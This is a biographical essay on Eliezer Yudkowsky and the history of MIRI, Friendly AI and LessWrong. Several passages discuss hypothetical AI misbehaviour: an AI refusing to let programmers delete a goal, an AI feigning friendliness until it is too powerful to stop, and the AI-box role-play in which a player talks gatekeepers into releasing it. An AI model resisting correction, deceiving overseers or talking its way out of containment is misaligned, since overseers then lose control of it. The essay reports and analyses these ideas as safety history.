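# Eliezer Yudkowsky: A Professional Biography

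## Self-education and early writing on the Singularity, to 2000

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is a self-taught American writer and AI theorist. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He began his career wanting to build superhuman AI as fast as possible and is now the best-known advocate of not building it.

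That ambition rested on the idea of the Singularity, a term popularized by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It refers to the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence emerges. After that the future is hard to predict, because minds smarter than ours will be shaping it. In the 1990s people who took this prospect seriously met on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement that wanted to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Its members discussed life extension, nanotechnology and AI, and Yudkowsky argued there regularly. He coined the term "seed AI" for an AI that starts out less intelligent than a person but can understand and improve its own design. Each improved version then improves itself again, continuing past the human level.

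### Schooling and self-study

Yudkowsky attended neither high school nor college, and the press has given two explanations. Kevin Roose reported in a September 2025 New York Times profile that Yudkowsky left school after eighth grade because of chronic illness. Wired had reported in April 2001 that he thought the Singularity was too near for an ordinary adolescence. Illness is the more likely explanation, because by his own account Yudkowsky came across the Singularity in Vinge's "True Names" in 1996, at about 16, when he had already left school. The idea therefore can't be why he left, though it may help explain why he never went back. The Wired explanation also dates from when he was 21 and promoting the Singularity in public.

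Yudkowsky had a low opinion of AI research, so he read cognitive psychology, neuroanatomy, evolutionary psychology and evolutionary biology, along with some AI. He thought AI research had collapsed after promising too much, and that the real answers would come from healthier sciences. He also refused to define intelligence. In his view, researchers kept defining it as something like logical reasoning, building a simple theorem-prover to match, and announcing that they had made an intelligent machine. He knew intuitively that he wanted a mind powerful enough to take stars apart for raw material, and he didn't want a definition to distract him from that goal.

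In a 2008 autobiographical post in the Sequences, his blog series, he called his disbelief in any mathematics of intelligence both one of his best mistakes and one of his worst. It helped him because he expected a puzzle with many pieces, so when he had a bright idea he kept reading instead of rushing to implement it. Neuroanatomy also gave him a better sense of what the parts of a mind might be. The mistake hurt him because "informal" came to mean "held to low standards", and without a definition to check against, sloppy reasoning could slip through. He had also been wrong to think the field was a wasteland. He had missed the good mathematics because he had read too few AI books, and those were written for too general an audience. One reader asked whether a university with a good AI department would have introduced him to that mathematics years earlier.

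### The Plan to Singularity

By 1998 Yudkowsky was publishing long documents on his own websites, among them *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a proposed design for a seed AI. On 28 April 1999 he wrote in his notes that he might be able to map the full path to the Singularity. The resulting document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which he revised through 2000, is the best single record of his early thinking. It describes the technologies, money and people that the project would take. He said that he wanted to change the future rather than predict it, and that he intended to spend his life doing so.

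He defined the goal as the existence of at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take things further. Failure meant any event that wiped out all intelligent life in the Solar System, and he counted billions of deaths as a partial failure. The threat he had in mind was nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He wrote that he had lived with that prospect since he was eleven. He expected armies to develop it at top speed and immediately use it for blackmail or attack, leading to nuclear war or something worse. He thought nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened, but that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best humans at every kind of thinking, could prevent this if it arrived first.

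His plan for getting there ran roughly as follows:

1. Volunteers and a small paid staff write Flare, a new programming language that stores programs and data in one format that is easy to annotate. Flare comes first because it is easier to build and explain than an AI, and because an early success would bring in people and credibility.
2. A second open-source project, Aicore, supplies a general framework for AI. Programmers add a module for each subject they want the system to reason about.
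3. Companies adopt Aicore because it makes software cheaper to write and debug. An industry grows up around it and improves it at its own expense.
4. The AI learns to translate any program into Flare and back into fast machine code. At that point it can read and improve its own code.
5. A dedicated project turns the best version of Aicore into Elisson, the actual seed AI, by explaining to it every part of its own design and the reasoning behind that design.
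6. Elisson redesigns itself past the human level.

Yudkowsky based the first three steps on the belief that a mind was too complex for any one team with a realistic budget to build. He therefore wanted to spread the work across an industry, as had happened with the Web. His model for what AI could already do was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had found original solutions in games and chip design. The products he imagined at this stage were mundane, chiefly tools to help programmers find bugs. He argued that humans have a visual cortex for seeing but nothing comparable for code, and that an AI could have such a thing. This idea reflected his reading in neuroanatomy, though his plan did not do so consistently. In 2008 he would give "stock-market trading module" as an example of the wrong way to divide up a mind, yet he had once expected programmers to write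 modules for subjects that included stock prices, although he meant those to sit on top of general modules for causes and goals. He also distrusted mathematics, writing that any thinking that one could formalise was "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence".

Yudkowsky argued that an AI near the human level would be good enough at programming to make its own design more efficient, which would make it more intelligent and so better at the next redesign. Evolution had never improved itself in this way, so he saw no reason for a self-improving AI to stall at the level humans happened to evolve to. He expected AI to go quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it, and thought a merely human-equivalent AI improbable.

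He expected the institute to then quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days. If it could afford one, it would also keep a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. The AI would use these to develop full nanotechnology in about two days. Microscopic machines would then spread unnoticed across the world until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. The AI would announce itself only after that.

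Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005. He allowed up to a year for a first public version of Flare, two or three years for an AI that did something impressive, and four years before it had many users, which left six years for everything else. He conceded that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic", and he called all the development times wild guesses. He estimated that about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would fund it for three years. He didn't want to run the organisation himself and advertised in the document for a founder.

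On these premises, Yudkowsky thought he had a duty to hurry. About 150,000 people die every day, and he expected the Singularity to end that. Delay also gave nanotechnology more time to arrive first, and he didn't think holding it back would work, because he believed that attempts to suppress a technology only did more damage. For the same reason, he opposed regulating AI. He proposed that Singularitarians (people who work to bring the Singularity about on purpose) should oppose such laws and, if they passed, evade them by moving the project to Australia or China or, as a last resort, by going underground. Two decades later, he changed his position and asked governments for this kind of ban.

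In hindsight, the plan's weak point is that Yudkowsky attributed nearly all the danger to nanotechnology and very little to the AI. He wanted precautions in the AI's goal system at the later stages. But when considering whether an AI might turn out less kind than a mind that began as a human, he wrote that he rather doubted it made a difference, and that in any case "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity. If a superintelligence may have bad goals, the case for speed fails, because winning the race could be as fatal as losing it. Yudkowsky changed his mind on this soon after the institute's founding.

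The plan went out of date even sooner. After July 2000 he added a note that the AI industry might be unnecessary, and that a private team could perhaps build a seed AI with far fewer resources. That September he wrote on the Extropians list, in the thread *Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000), that the whole seed AI project should cost less than a typical large corporation had spent preparing its computers for the year 2000. In a reply to his own message, he added that he could be "big-time wrong", and that "expect" had been too strong a word and "currently visualize" was more accurate. His estimate of the resources needed had fallen as he understood AI better, but he said that for all he knew it would start rising thirty seconds after the project began.

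In that exchange, as he often did at the time, he made an extreme claim, said openly how shaky it was, and kept it. His estimate had fallen from an entire industry to one company's maintenance budget. Nobody had built a working system in between, so the drop reflected only a change in his ideas.

### The early forecasts and the argument over them

Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and no other breakthrough intervened. He expected AI in 2020 and "uploading", the transfer of a human mind to a computer, in 2040. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, a date he moved to 2010 or earlier after news of technical advances and large investments. AI would therefore come a decade after nanotechnology, which was too late, but he thought extra effort could speed up AI more easily than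 uploading, so he set a target of 2005 to 2010 for AI.

By 2001 the target had become more like a prediction. The institute's "best guess" was that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", though it said this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky now expected to succeed at about the time by which he had previously needed to.

No such AI appeared by 2010 or by 2020, and atom-by-atom manufacturing of the kind he feared still does not exist. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) cited these failed forecasts as part of a case against relying on Yudkowsky's judgement. Garfinkel was responding to Yudkowsky's recent statements that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. He argued that people should give those estimates no more weight than they would give to anyone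 else who is clever and has thought about AI risk for a long time. The nanotechnology forecast mattered most to Garfinkel because it closely resembled the current one. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than other people that an emerging technology would soon bring disaster. Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had been about twenty, but thought that this was not all that young and that few people of that age found an organisation on such a belief and give it years of their working lives.

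Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples, and he later conceded that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record, and that people who never make large claims have no misses to list. He agreed, however, that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. Garfinkel replied that original thinking and giving reliable probabilities are separate skills.

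Yudkowsky had already addressed his early writing before Garfinkel's post. His website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In a 2021 dialogue, he referred to his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who had written in 1999 that the realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, and for nanotechnological war before 2015. He accepted that someone might find this relevant, but refused to treat his own failure as proof that nobody else could forecast better. He also thought it unfair to judge a 1999 forecast by later standards, since almost nobody then put probability distributions on such forecasts, and he gave his younger self credit for being wrong clearly enough to notice it.

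The point about probability distributions does not fit his own record. He had given one for nanotechnology, with a 95% range ending in 2020, in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he also wrote that beliefs should take the form of "curves and probabilities". His forecast went wrong because of the evidence he used. He started from expert guesses, including a date of 2015 from Eric Drexler, the engineer most closely associated with nanotechnology, and added to the experts' error by moving their dates earlier in response to encouraging news. That is a fair reason to discount his dates and his stated confidence, but it has much less bearing on his later arguments about what a superintelligence would do, which do not depend on when one arrives.

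## The Singularity Institute and the turn to Friendly AI, 2000 to 2012

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence about seven months after he posted the first full version of *The Plan to Singularity*. He incorporated it as a nonprofit under Georgia law on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he knew from the Extropians' email list, and Sabine Stoeckel, who later became Sabine Atkins. The date comes from the institute's own web page, preserved in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A Wikipedia article of the time, reposted as *Yudkowsky* (2005), gives 22 July and places the founding in Atlanta. The institute's page is better evidence for the date, but Atlanta is probably right, since the institute was based in the area until 2005.

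Writers call Yudkowsky both "founder" and "co-founder", and both are defensible. Three people incorporated the institute, so "co-founder" is formally correct. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a short biography that gets the year wrong by one, also uses "co-founder". But the idea and the research programme were his, and the institute did not hire a second full-time employee until March 2004. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, uses "founder". As he had wanted, Yudkowsky did not run the institute. In September 2000 Atkins was signing his emails as Director and Yudkowsky was signing his as Research Fellow.

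The institute's purpose was to reach superhuman AI sooner. That September Natasha Vita-More, a fellow transhumanist, asked whether the institute meant to study the Singularity or to exercise a belief system. "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He stated the same aim more formally in his notice in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* (2001), writing that the staff would design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first mind beyond the human level.

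Yudkowsky had not worried much about what a superintelligence would want. He had reasoned that it would discover real moral values if they existed, and that if none existed, nothing of value could be lost. By the autumn of 2000 his view was already changing. Brian Atkins wrote in October that when Yudkowsky spoke of the Singularity he meant a friendly one, and the institute's tax return for 2000 lists its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI.

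### Creating Friendly AI

Yudkowsky made his first full attempt at the problem in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length work published that June. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, however it works inside. He ruled out any solution that depended on the AI being unintelligent or deceived, because it would fail once the AI improved itself. He also told designers to assume that they could not contain an AI by force. In March and July 2002 he tested a version of this assumption by playing an AI locked in a box, while a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. Both volunteers let him out, which suggests that other volunteers might do the same but is weaker evidence about trained staff.

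The central difficulty was correcting an AI's goals. Suppose an AI has three goals that it regards as right by definition, and its programmers want to delete the third. If the AI allows this, its future self will pursue only two of its present goals instead of all three. That is worse by its present standards, so it refuses, even without malice or an instinct for survival.

Yudkowsky's answer was to have the AI treat its written goals as guesses about what its programmers were trying to describe. Whatever the programmers said later would be further evidence about the same thing, so the AI should welcome correction as a way to pursue its goal more accurately. He called the approach "external reference semantics" because the goal refers to something outside the AI's own description of it.

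He worked through the arithmetic. Suppose the AI thinks some action is 90% likely to be Friendly. It also believes that its programmers would object to 90% of unFriendly actions, and would object to a Friendly one by mistake only once in 10,000 cases. A programmer now types that the action is unFriendly. Picture 100,000 possible worlds:

- In 90,000 the action is Friendly, and the programmer objects by mistake in 9 of them.
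- In 10,000 the action is unFriendly, and the programmer objects in 9,000 of them.

The AI has heard an objection, so it must be in one of 9,009 worlds, and the action is unFriendly in 9,000 of them. A single typed sentence therefore raises its estimate that the action is unFriendly from 10% to 99.9%.

All of this depends on the AI believing that its programmers know what Friendliness is and usually report it honestly, and the programmers would have typed in that belief too. Yudkowsky admitted this was circular but did not think the problem was fatal. He also warned that attaching probabilities to goals would not be enough, because a badly specified system would end up pursuing whatever signal adjusted the probabilities, seeking the programmers' approval rather than the thing they approved of.

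Accepting correction also doesn't help if the correction comes too late. In one of Yudkowsky's comic scenarios, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it starts turning the universe into copies of him. An improved version agrees at once to change its goals, but it has already converted the Midwest. Only the last version checks before acting, because it has learned that asking takes ten seconds and a mistake can destroy a region.

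Yudkowsky also foresaw that an AI whose goals had gone wrong might pretend to be Friendly until it was too powerful to stop. He proposed a "flight recorder" that would log every input, so that investigators could reconstruct any past state of the AI's mind and look for the moment when the AI decided to hide something. He thought only very rich projects could afford one. His cheaper substitute was a system that would write readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to a record the AI couldn't alter.

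Much of this has aged well as a statement of the problem, but the design was thin, because Yudkowsky described how the AI ought to regard its goals without showing how to build one that did. He was also very hopeful, expecting that an AI given a good enough start would repair errors in its goals and even in its makers' philosophy, so that any competent team would arrive at the same Friendly AI.

The futurists he knew were impressed, and Eric Drexler and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel supplied endorsements. Wired reported on the project in April 2001, when a draft was circulating. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was less impressed. He said he wasn't concerned, because making a system reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy. He was right that intelligence was a long way off in 2001, but the difficulty of one problem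 is no evidence that the next one is easy. Yudkowsky's example of the three goals suggests that friendliness might not be easy, because a more capable system would be better at refusing correction.

### The change of mind

Even after noticing the problem, Yudkowsky kept to his plan. In July 2001 the institute launched Flare, the programming language from that plan, and he still meant to build a seed AI as soon as he could. He gave up that goal over the next year and a half. His 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* explains why.

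In late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and asked what they would have done. He concluded that much of the material was too vague to do anything, and that to the extent it was coherent, it would have killed him and everyone else. He tried not to dramatise this, since he had never been close to a working AI and it would have flattered him to claim that he had nearly destroyed the world. But he had fully intended to write the code, so the fact that he had none did not fully excuse him.

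He was troubled that he had reached that position through careful argument. He had considered the chance of a fundamental mistake and found reasons to accept it. But such arguments only compare options. They can correctly show that going ahead is better than the alternatives, or that one team is more careful than its rivals, even when going ahead would be lethal. He was "not being graded on a curve", as he put it, because whether a program kills people depends on what it does, however well someone reasoned before running it.

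Ignorance made this worse, since he had felt free to proceed partly because he didn't know that his plan would fail. Someone who doesn't understand how minds work can't estimate the consequences of not understanding them. Safe designs are a tiny fraction of all possible designs, so "you can't prove it won't work" is little reassurance. The only rule that would have saved his younger self was to refuse to proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

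He thought he had missed this for so long because he had never felt that the Singularity could go wrong. He had assumed that if humanity survived to reach it, the superintelligence would be too smart to turn out badly.

So he stopped planning to write code and set out to learn what he didn't know. He wrote that this lost him respect among AI researchers, who respected people who had code, or who at least said they were ready to write it given the money. They had no category for someone who intended to build a general AI, admitted that he couldn't yet, and was working on the missing theory. The institute also dropped Flare, after deciding that inventing a language for AI only reflected ignorance of the underlying problem.

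In November 2002 the Atkinses, who had been paying for Yudkowsky's fellowship, told supporters that their personal finances no longer allowed it. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that the fellowship paid $24,000 a year and included rent-free housing on property the couple owned. Another donor had covered four more months. After that he would live on savings, and then look for a job that left him some energy for the work, an outcome he said he would count as failure. He had little hope of support from the big foundations because he thought their committee members were too afraid of looking foolish to one another.

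In the comments on the 2008 essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought the theory would take longer to develop than the first powerful AI, so a team that worked out the theory first was unlikely to win the race. Another commenter replied that winning would be worthless if the team's AI was no better than what its rivals would have launched.

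That reply is sound, but it doesn't address Legg's worry that holding back won't make anyone safe if someone else will build an unsafe AI anyway. In the essay, Yudkowsky mostly diagnosed the people who raise this point. He suspected that they can vividly imagine losing a race but can't imagine their own mistake killing everyone. That may be true of many of them, but it doesn't answer their objection. His rule covers when a single team should stop, so it protects the world only if every team follows it.

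A less polite commenter compared Yudkowsky to a man who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it all his life. The commenter said that work can never fail if it never produces anything testable. The worry was fair, and the institute later faced the same criticism again.

Yudkowsky's accounts of when his views changed largely agree. Yudkowsky and Soares write that he realised in 2001 that a superintelligence would not necessarily be friendly, and in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard. In the essay, he is also aware of the problem in 2001 but carries on regardless, and the change comes in late 2002. The only real discrepancy, between late 2002 and 2003, is a matter of months and hardly matters. 2001 may even be late for the first realisation, given what Atkins was writing in October 2000.

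### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Creating Friendly AI* had made the programmers the authority on what the AI should want. In May 2004 Yudkowsky gave that role to humanity. Under "coherent extrapolated volition", which he first called "collective volition", the AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it acts where those improved wishes agree. He wanted to avoid permanently imposing the morals of one group of programmers, or of one century. The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether the improved wishes would agree. The result may also depend on how the wishes are improved, such as whether people learn the facts before or after they reflect, or how much they may change before they no longer count as themselves. Somebody has to choose those rules, and that choice reintroduces the programmers' own values.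 Yudkowsky offered no way to compute any of it. He seems not to have regarded the proposal as final, since he wrote that the document should stay current until late June.

### California, Thiel and the Summits

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told supporters that the institute needed an executive director and some extremely bright programmers, and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. The planned book became the blog posts behind LessWrong. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and a fundraising drive that summer and autumn raised $35,000. In October the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom joined a new advisory board, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil soon followed.

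In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived. The move helped it raise money within a year. Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, offered to match donations up to $100,000 in a drive that ran from December 2005 to February 2006, and the institute raised the full amount. Thiel joined the advisory board that February. According to Timelines, he and his foundation remained important funders until 2015.

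Thiel also helped to pay for the first Singularity Summit, a public conference held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The institute ran seven Summits in all, moving between the Bay Area and New York, and sold the event to Singularity University in December 2012, shortly before changing its name. The Summits drew attention to the institute. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), staff described them as slightly profitable and put Yudkowsky's salary at $80,000, more than three times his old fellowship.

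It is less clear how far the Summits served his purpose. They gathered people who were excited about the future, many of whom wanted it to come faster. The institute itself was inconsistent on this. In 2007 it made Goertzel its director of research. In 2008, six years after Yudkowsky had decided he was not ready to write code, it gave a grant to start OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build a general AI. Support for OpenCog faded after Emerson left in early 2009. Goertzel stepped down in 2010 and that October published an essay explaining why he didn't believe what he called the institute's "Scary Idea".

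### Karnofsky's critique

The most thorough criticism of the institute in these years came from GiveWell, a potential funder. GiveWell (2010) had already concluded that AI risk deserved serious discussion but that the institute was not a strong choice for donors. In May 2012 its co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell still would not recommend the institute. He had interviewed the staff and debated their case with one of the institute's donors, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was on the first call with Tallinn.

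Karnofsky made three objections to the institute's argument. In the first, he supposed that the institute had built a superintelligence with a proof of Friendliness that 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. The proof might contain an error or prove the wrong thing, or the AI might have a flawed picture of the world. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that this one could not be tested before it was carried out.

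Karnofsky then asked why anyone should build an AI that acts on its own. Google Maps finds the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. He called this kind of software a "tool", as opposed to an "agent", which works out the best action and then takes it. Nearly all software worked as a tool, he said, and a superhuman tool could help people solve the safety problem before anyone built an agent. He complained that the institute had hardly discussed this possibility.

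His remaining objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. It required a sudden jump to general AI in a world that earlier, lesser AI had not changed much. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. Perhaps, as with existing software, making a system more intelligent would mean making it more helpful. Halevy had said something similar in 2001.

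He was just as hard on the organisation. He said it published little for its size, and its staff seemed to spend more time on blogging and rationality training than on AI. They appeared to think themselves unusually rational but lacked the achievements to show it. Its famous supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, had not publicly endorsed its arguments, and their talks made him suspect that they disagreed with those arguments. The theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, also bothered him. He concluded that donors would probably do more for the institute's own cause by withholding their money.

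Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, conceded to Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. In July he added that two former employees had taken the money, and that the institute had won court judgments against both but so far recovered only several thousand dollars. Yudkowsky welcomed the critique as only the second informed attempt to criticise the institute, after his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

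Yudkowsky conceded less on the substance. He replied that tool AI was one proposal among many, and that nobody could fault the institute for failing to rebut it in advance. He also thought the comparison with Google Maps failed because nobody could check a superintelligence's plan for curing cancer or running an economy the way a driver can check a route. The AI would have to pick out the consequences that people care about and explain them, which would require much of the understanding of human values that Friendly AI was meant to supply.

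Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange, partly because Karnofsky himself suggested that people could let a tool collect its own data and skip steps of human review as it proved reliable. Each of these changes is reasonable, but enough of them turn a tool into an agent. Karnofsky was stronger on the danger of relying on an untested theory. Yudkowsky said that he wanted proofs to keep an AI's goals stable through many rounds of self-modification, and that he had never expected them to guarantee a good outcome. This corrected a misreading, but the theory was still untested.

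Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and became one of the institute's main funders. Open Philanthropy gave the institute about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years. By July 2022 its grants came to more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute had different leaders and a much narrower focus on mathematical research when it received the grants, so they are weak evidence that Karnofsky had come to think his 2012 objections were wrong.

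## Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the writing on rationality

Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the institute's staff seemed to spend more time on blogging and rationality training than on AI. This was deliberate on Yudkowsky's part. He had spent years trying to recruit people directly to work on safe AI, and few had joined. On SL4, a transhumanist mailing list he created around 2001, he often lost patience with people who he thought couldn't reason well enough to follow the argument. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried to teach people Bayes' theorem, failed, and went to work on AI himself. When that also went slowly, he decided to teach reasoning first, in the hope that some of his readers would become AI safety researchers.

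He gave his reasons in a February 2009 post called *And Say No More Of It*. He wrote that his attempt to launch a movement around the Singularity "just wasn't getting traction", so he would produce rationalists first and then try to recruit some of them. In 2011 he argued that AI research could not compete for donations with a charity for sick kittens unless donors knew about errors such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much for a few victims as for a great many. He added that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics.

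He thought the plan would fail if he used rationality merely to draw people to AI, because a writer who keeps steering the conversation towards AI teaches nobody to think. AI also tended to drain enthusiasm from everything else. In theory, someone handing out flyers about clear thinking should be keener if the flyers might also help a Friendly AI project, but he wrote that in practice the flyers seemed dull next to building the AI. He therefore asked for a two-month ban on discussing AI and the Singularity when his new site opened.

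Some readers doubted that he could serve two purposes at once. In *A question of rationality*, posted in December 2009, one asked why anyone should give money to the institute while its chief researcher was busy with a book, and whether the world could be at stake if he had time to write one. This reader assumed that the project most lacked Yudkowsky's own research time. Yudkowsky thought it lacked people and money, and he seems to have been right, since by about 2013 the institute had enough supporters for him to go back to research. It is harder to tell whether the training made anyone a better judge of AI, because readers who finished hundreds of his essays and agreed with him may have learned to reason well or may have been inclined to agree from the start.

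### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Yudkowsky did most of this writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, edited it, and Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, sponsored it, according to the blog's introduction. The blog had a few dozen authors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to its *About* page. From August 2007 Yudkowsky posted daily because he suspected that a deadline would make him write faster. In *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky (2008) called the experiment "a smashing success" and put the traffic at about a quarter of a million page views a month.

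In early 2009 he moved to his own site, LessWrong, and took his old posts with him. Writers disagree about whether it opened in February or March, because it opened in stages. On 27 February Yudkowsky announced in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong* that a test version was live. Readers could register and comment, but only administrators could post. On 5 March, in *Posting now enabled*, Yudkowsky (2009) opened posting to anyone whose comments had earned 20 upvotes. Slate Star Codex's *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014) counts from about that date, and EA Forum also gives early March. February is the better date for the site's opening, though it only became a community blog in March.

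At its peak, between 2011 and 2013, LessWrong had more than 15,000 page views a day. Then its best writers began to leave. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of its most popular contributors, started Slate Star Codex in 2013, and other members turned to projects in the Bay Area. Activity fell until 2017, when a team led by Oliver Habryka relaunched the site, and then recovered, according to Ruben Bloom's *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019). By then LessWrong's readers had formed a wider rationalist community, which overlapped heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% said they had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2020 the figure was 8.2%, as the movement found other ways to recruit.

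### What the Sequences teach

The posts Yudkowsky brought with him became known as the Sequences. Much of their method comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. He had already explained the theorem in an essay for beginners, and Read the Sequences has an abridged version, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes’s Theorem*.

His main example is a breast cancer test. Of women screened routinely at age forty, 1% have the disease. The test detects 80% of cases but also wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. He asks how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer.

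Most doctors say between 70% and 80%. To find the right answer, picture 10,000 women:

- 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive.
- 9,900 do not have cancer, and about 950 of them test positive anyway.

That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 are real. The woman's chance of having cancer is 80/1,030, or about 7.8%. The theorem gives the same result directly, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

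P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

The doctors had confused the chance that a sick woman tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive is sick. Only about 15% of doctors got the answer right when the problem used percentages, against 46% when it used counts of women. A positive result is still informative, since it raises the estimate almost eightfold. But the final estimate also depends on the starting estimate, called the prior. If one woman in a million had the disease, a positive result would raise a woman's chance of having it to only about eight in a million. Yudkowsky had used the same arithmetic in 2001 to work out how much an AI should learn from a programmer's objection.

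He concluded from this mathematics that if there is a correct way to learn from evidence, then thinking is a process that a machine can carry out, and the human brain is one rather faulty example. Many of the Sequences describe the brain's faults. People often choose a conclusion first and then collect arguments for it, which does nothing to make the conclusion true. They are especially bad at thinking about politics, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong/Article summaries* gives his evolutionary explanation, that being on the wrong side of a political dispute could once get a person killed. Yudkowsky also used himself as an example. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky, 2017) collects twelve posts about his intellectual history, including how he had argued himself into trusting a superintelligence to be good.

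In other essays, Yudkowsky sets out parts of his argument about AI. He argues that evolution selected humans only for spreading their genes, yet produced people who enjoy sweet food and use contraception. Selecting strongly for one goal can therefore produce a mind that wants something else. Human minds are also a tiny fraction of all possible minds, so it makes little sense to ask what "AIs" will want as if they were a single group with shared wants. Human values also have many parts, and an AI that had learned all of them except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated forever.

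A reader can accept the theorem without accepting all of this. In the screening example, medical studies supply the three numbers. Nobody has run such studies on superintelligence, so two careful Bayesians can start from different priors, see the same evidence and still disagree widely. Yudkowsky's argument with his co-blogger went roughly this way.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky called such rapid growth "foom". MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of more than 700 pages.

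Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to surpass people eventually, and Hanson expected the economy to grow dramatically faster when they did. He pointed out that economic growth had already sped up twice, with farming and then with industry, and that another change of the same size could make the economy double in weeks or months. Hanson thought the speedup would happen across the whole economy, while Yudkowsky thought it could happen inside one project.

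Yudkowsky argued that a modest improvement in a mind's design can bring an enormous gain in ability. Human brains are only about three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and are built from similar parts, yet humans went to the Moon. Humans have also never been able to redesign their own brains, whereas a seed AI could redesign itself. He compared this self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor. As long as each fission caused, on average, slightly less than one more, the reaction died away. When the figure reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled about every two minutes, although the physicists had only added a little more uranium. An AI might likewise seem unimpressive until its improvements began to lead to further improvements, and then pass everyone else in weeks or even hours.

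Hanson argued that farming and industry had transformed the world without any single group keeping the gains to itself, because people trade, copy and change employers. He used the example of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose laboratory developed the mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The tools were good, but the team did not come to dominate the computer industry. Hanson thought that most progress came from many small innovations and a great deal of accumulated knowledge, and that no one team could produce enough of these to outpace everyone else.

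Much of the dispute was about method. Hanson distrusted theories that nobody had tested against past cases. Yudkowsky replied that no mind had ever redesigned itself, so past growth rates could not settle the question. The answer affects how much Friendly AI matters. If one AI pulls far ahead, its goals determine everyone's future, and Friendly AI becomes the most important problem in the world. One badly designed system is a smaller disaster if many AIs develop together in an economy, where laws and trade may restrain them.

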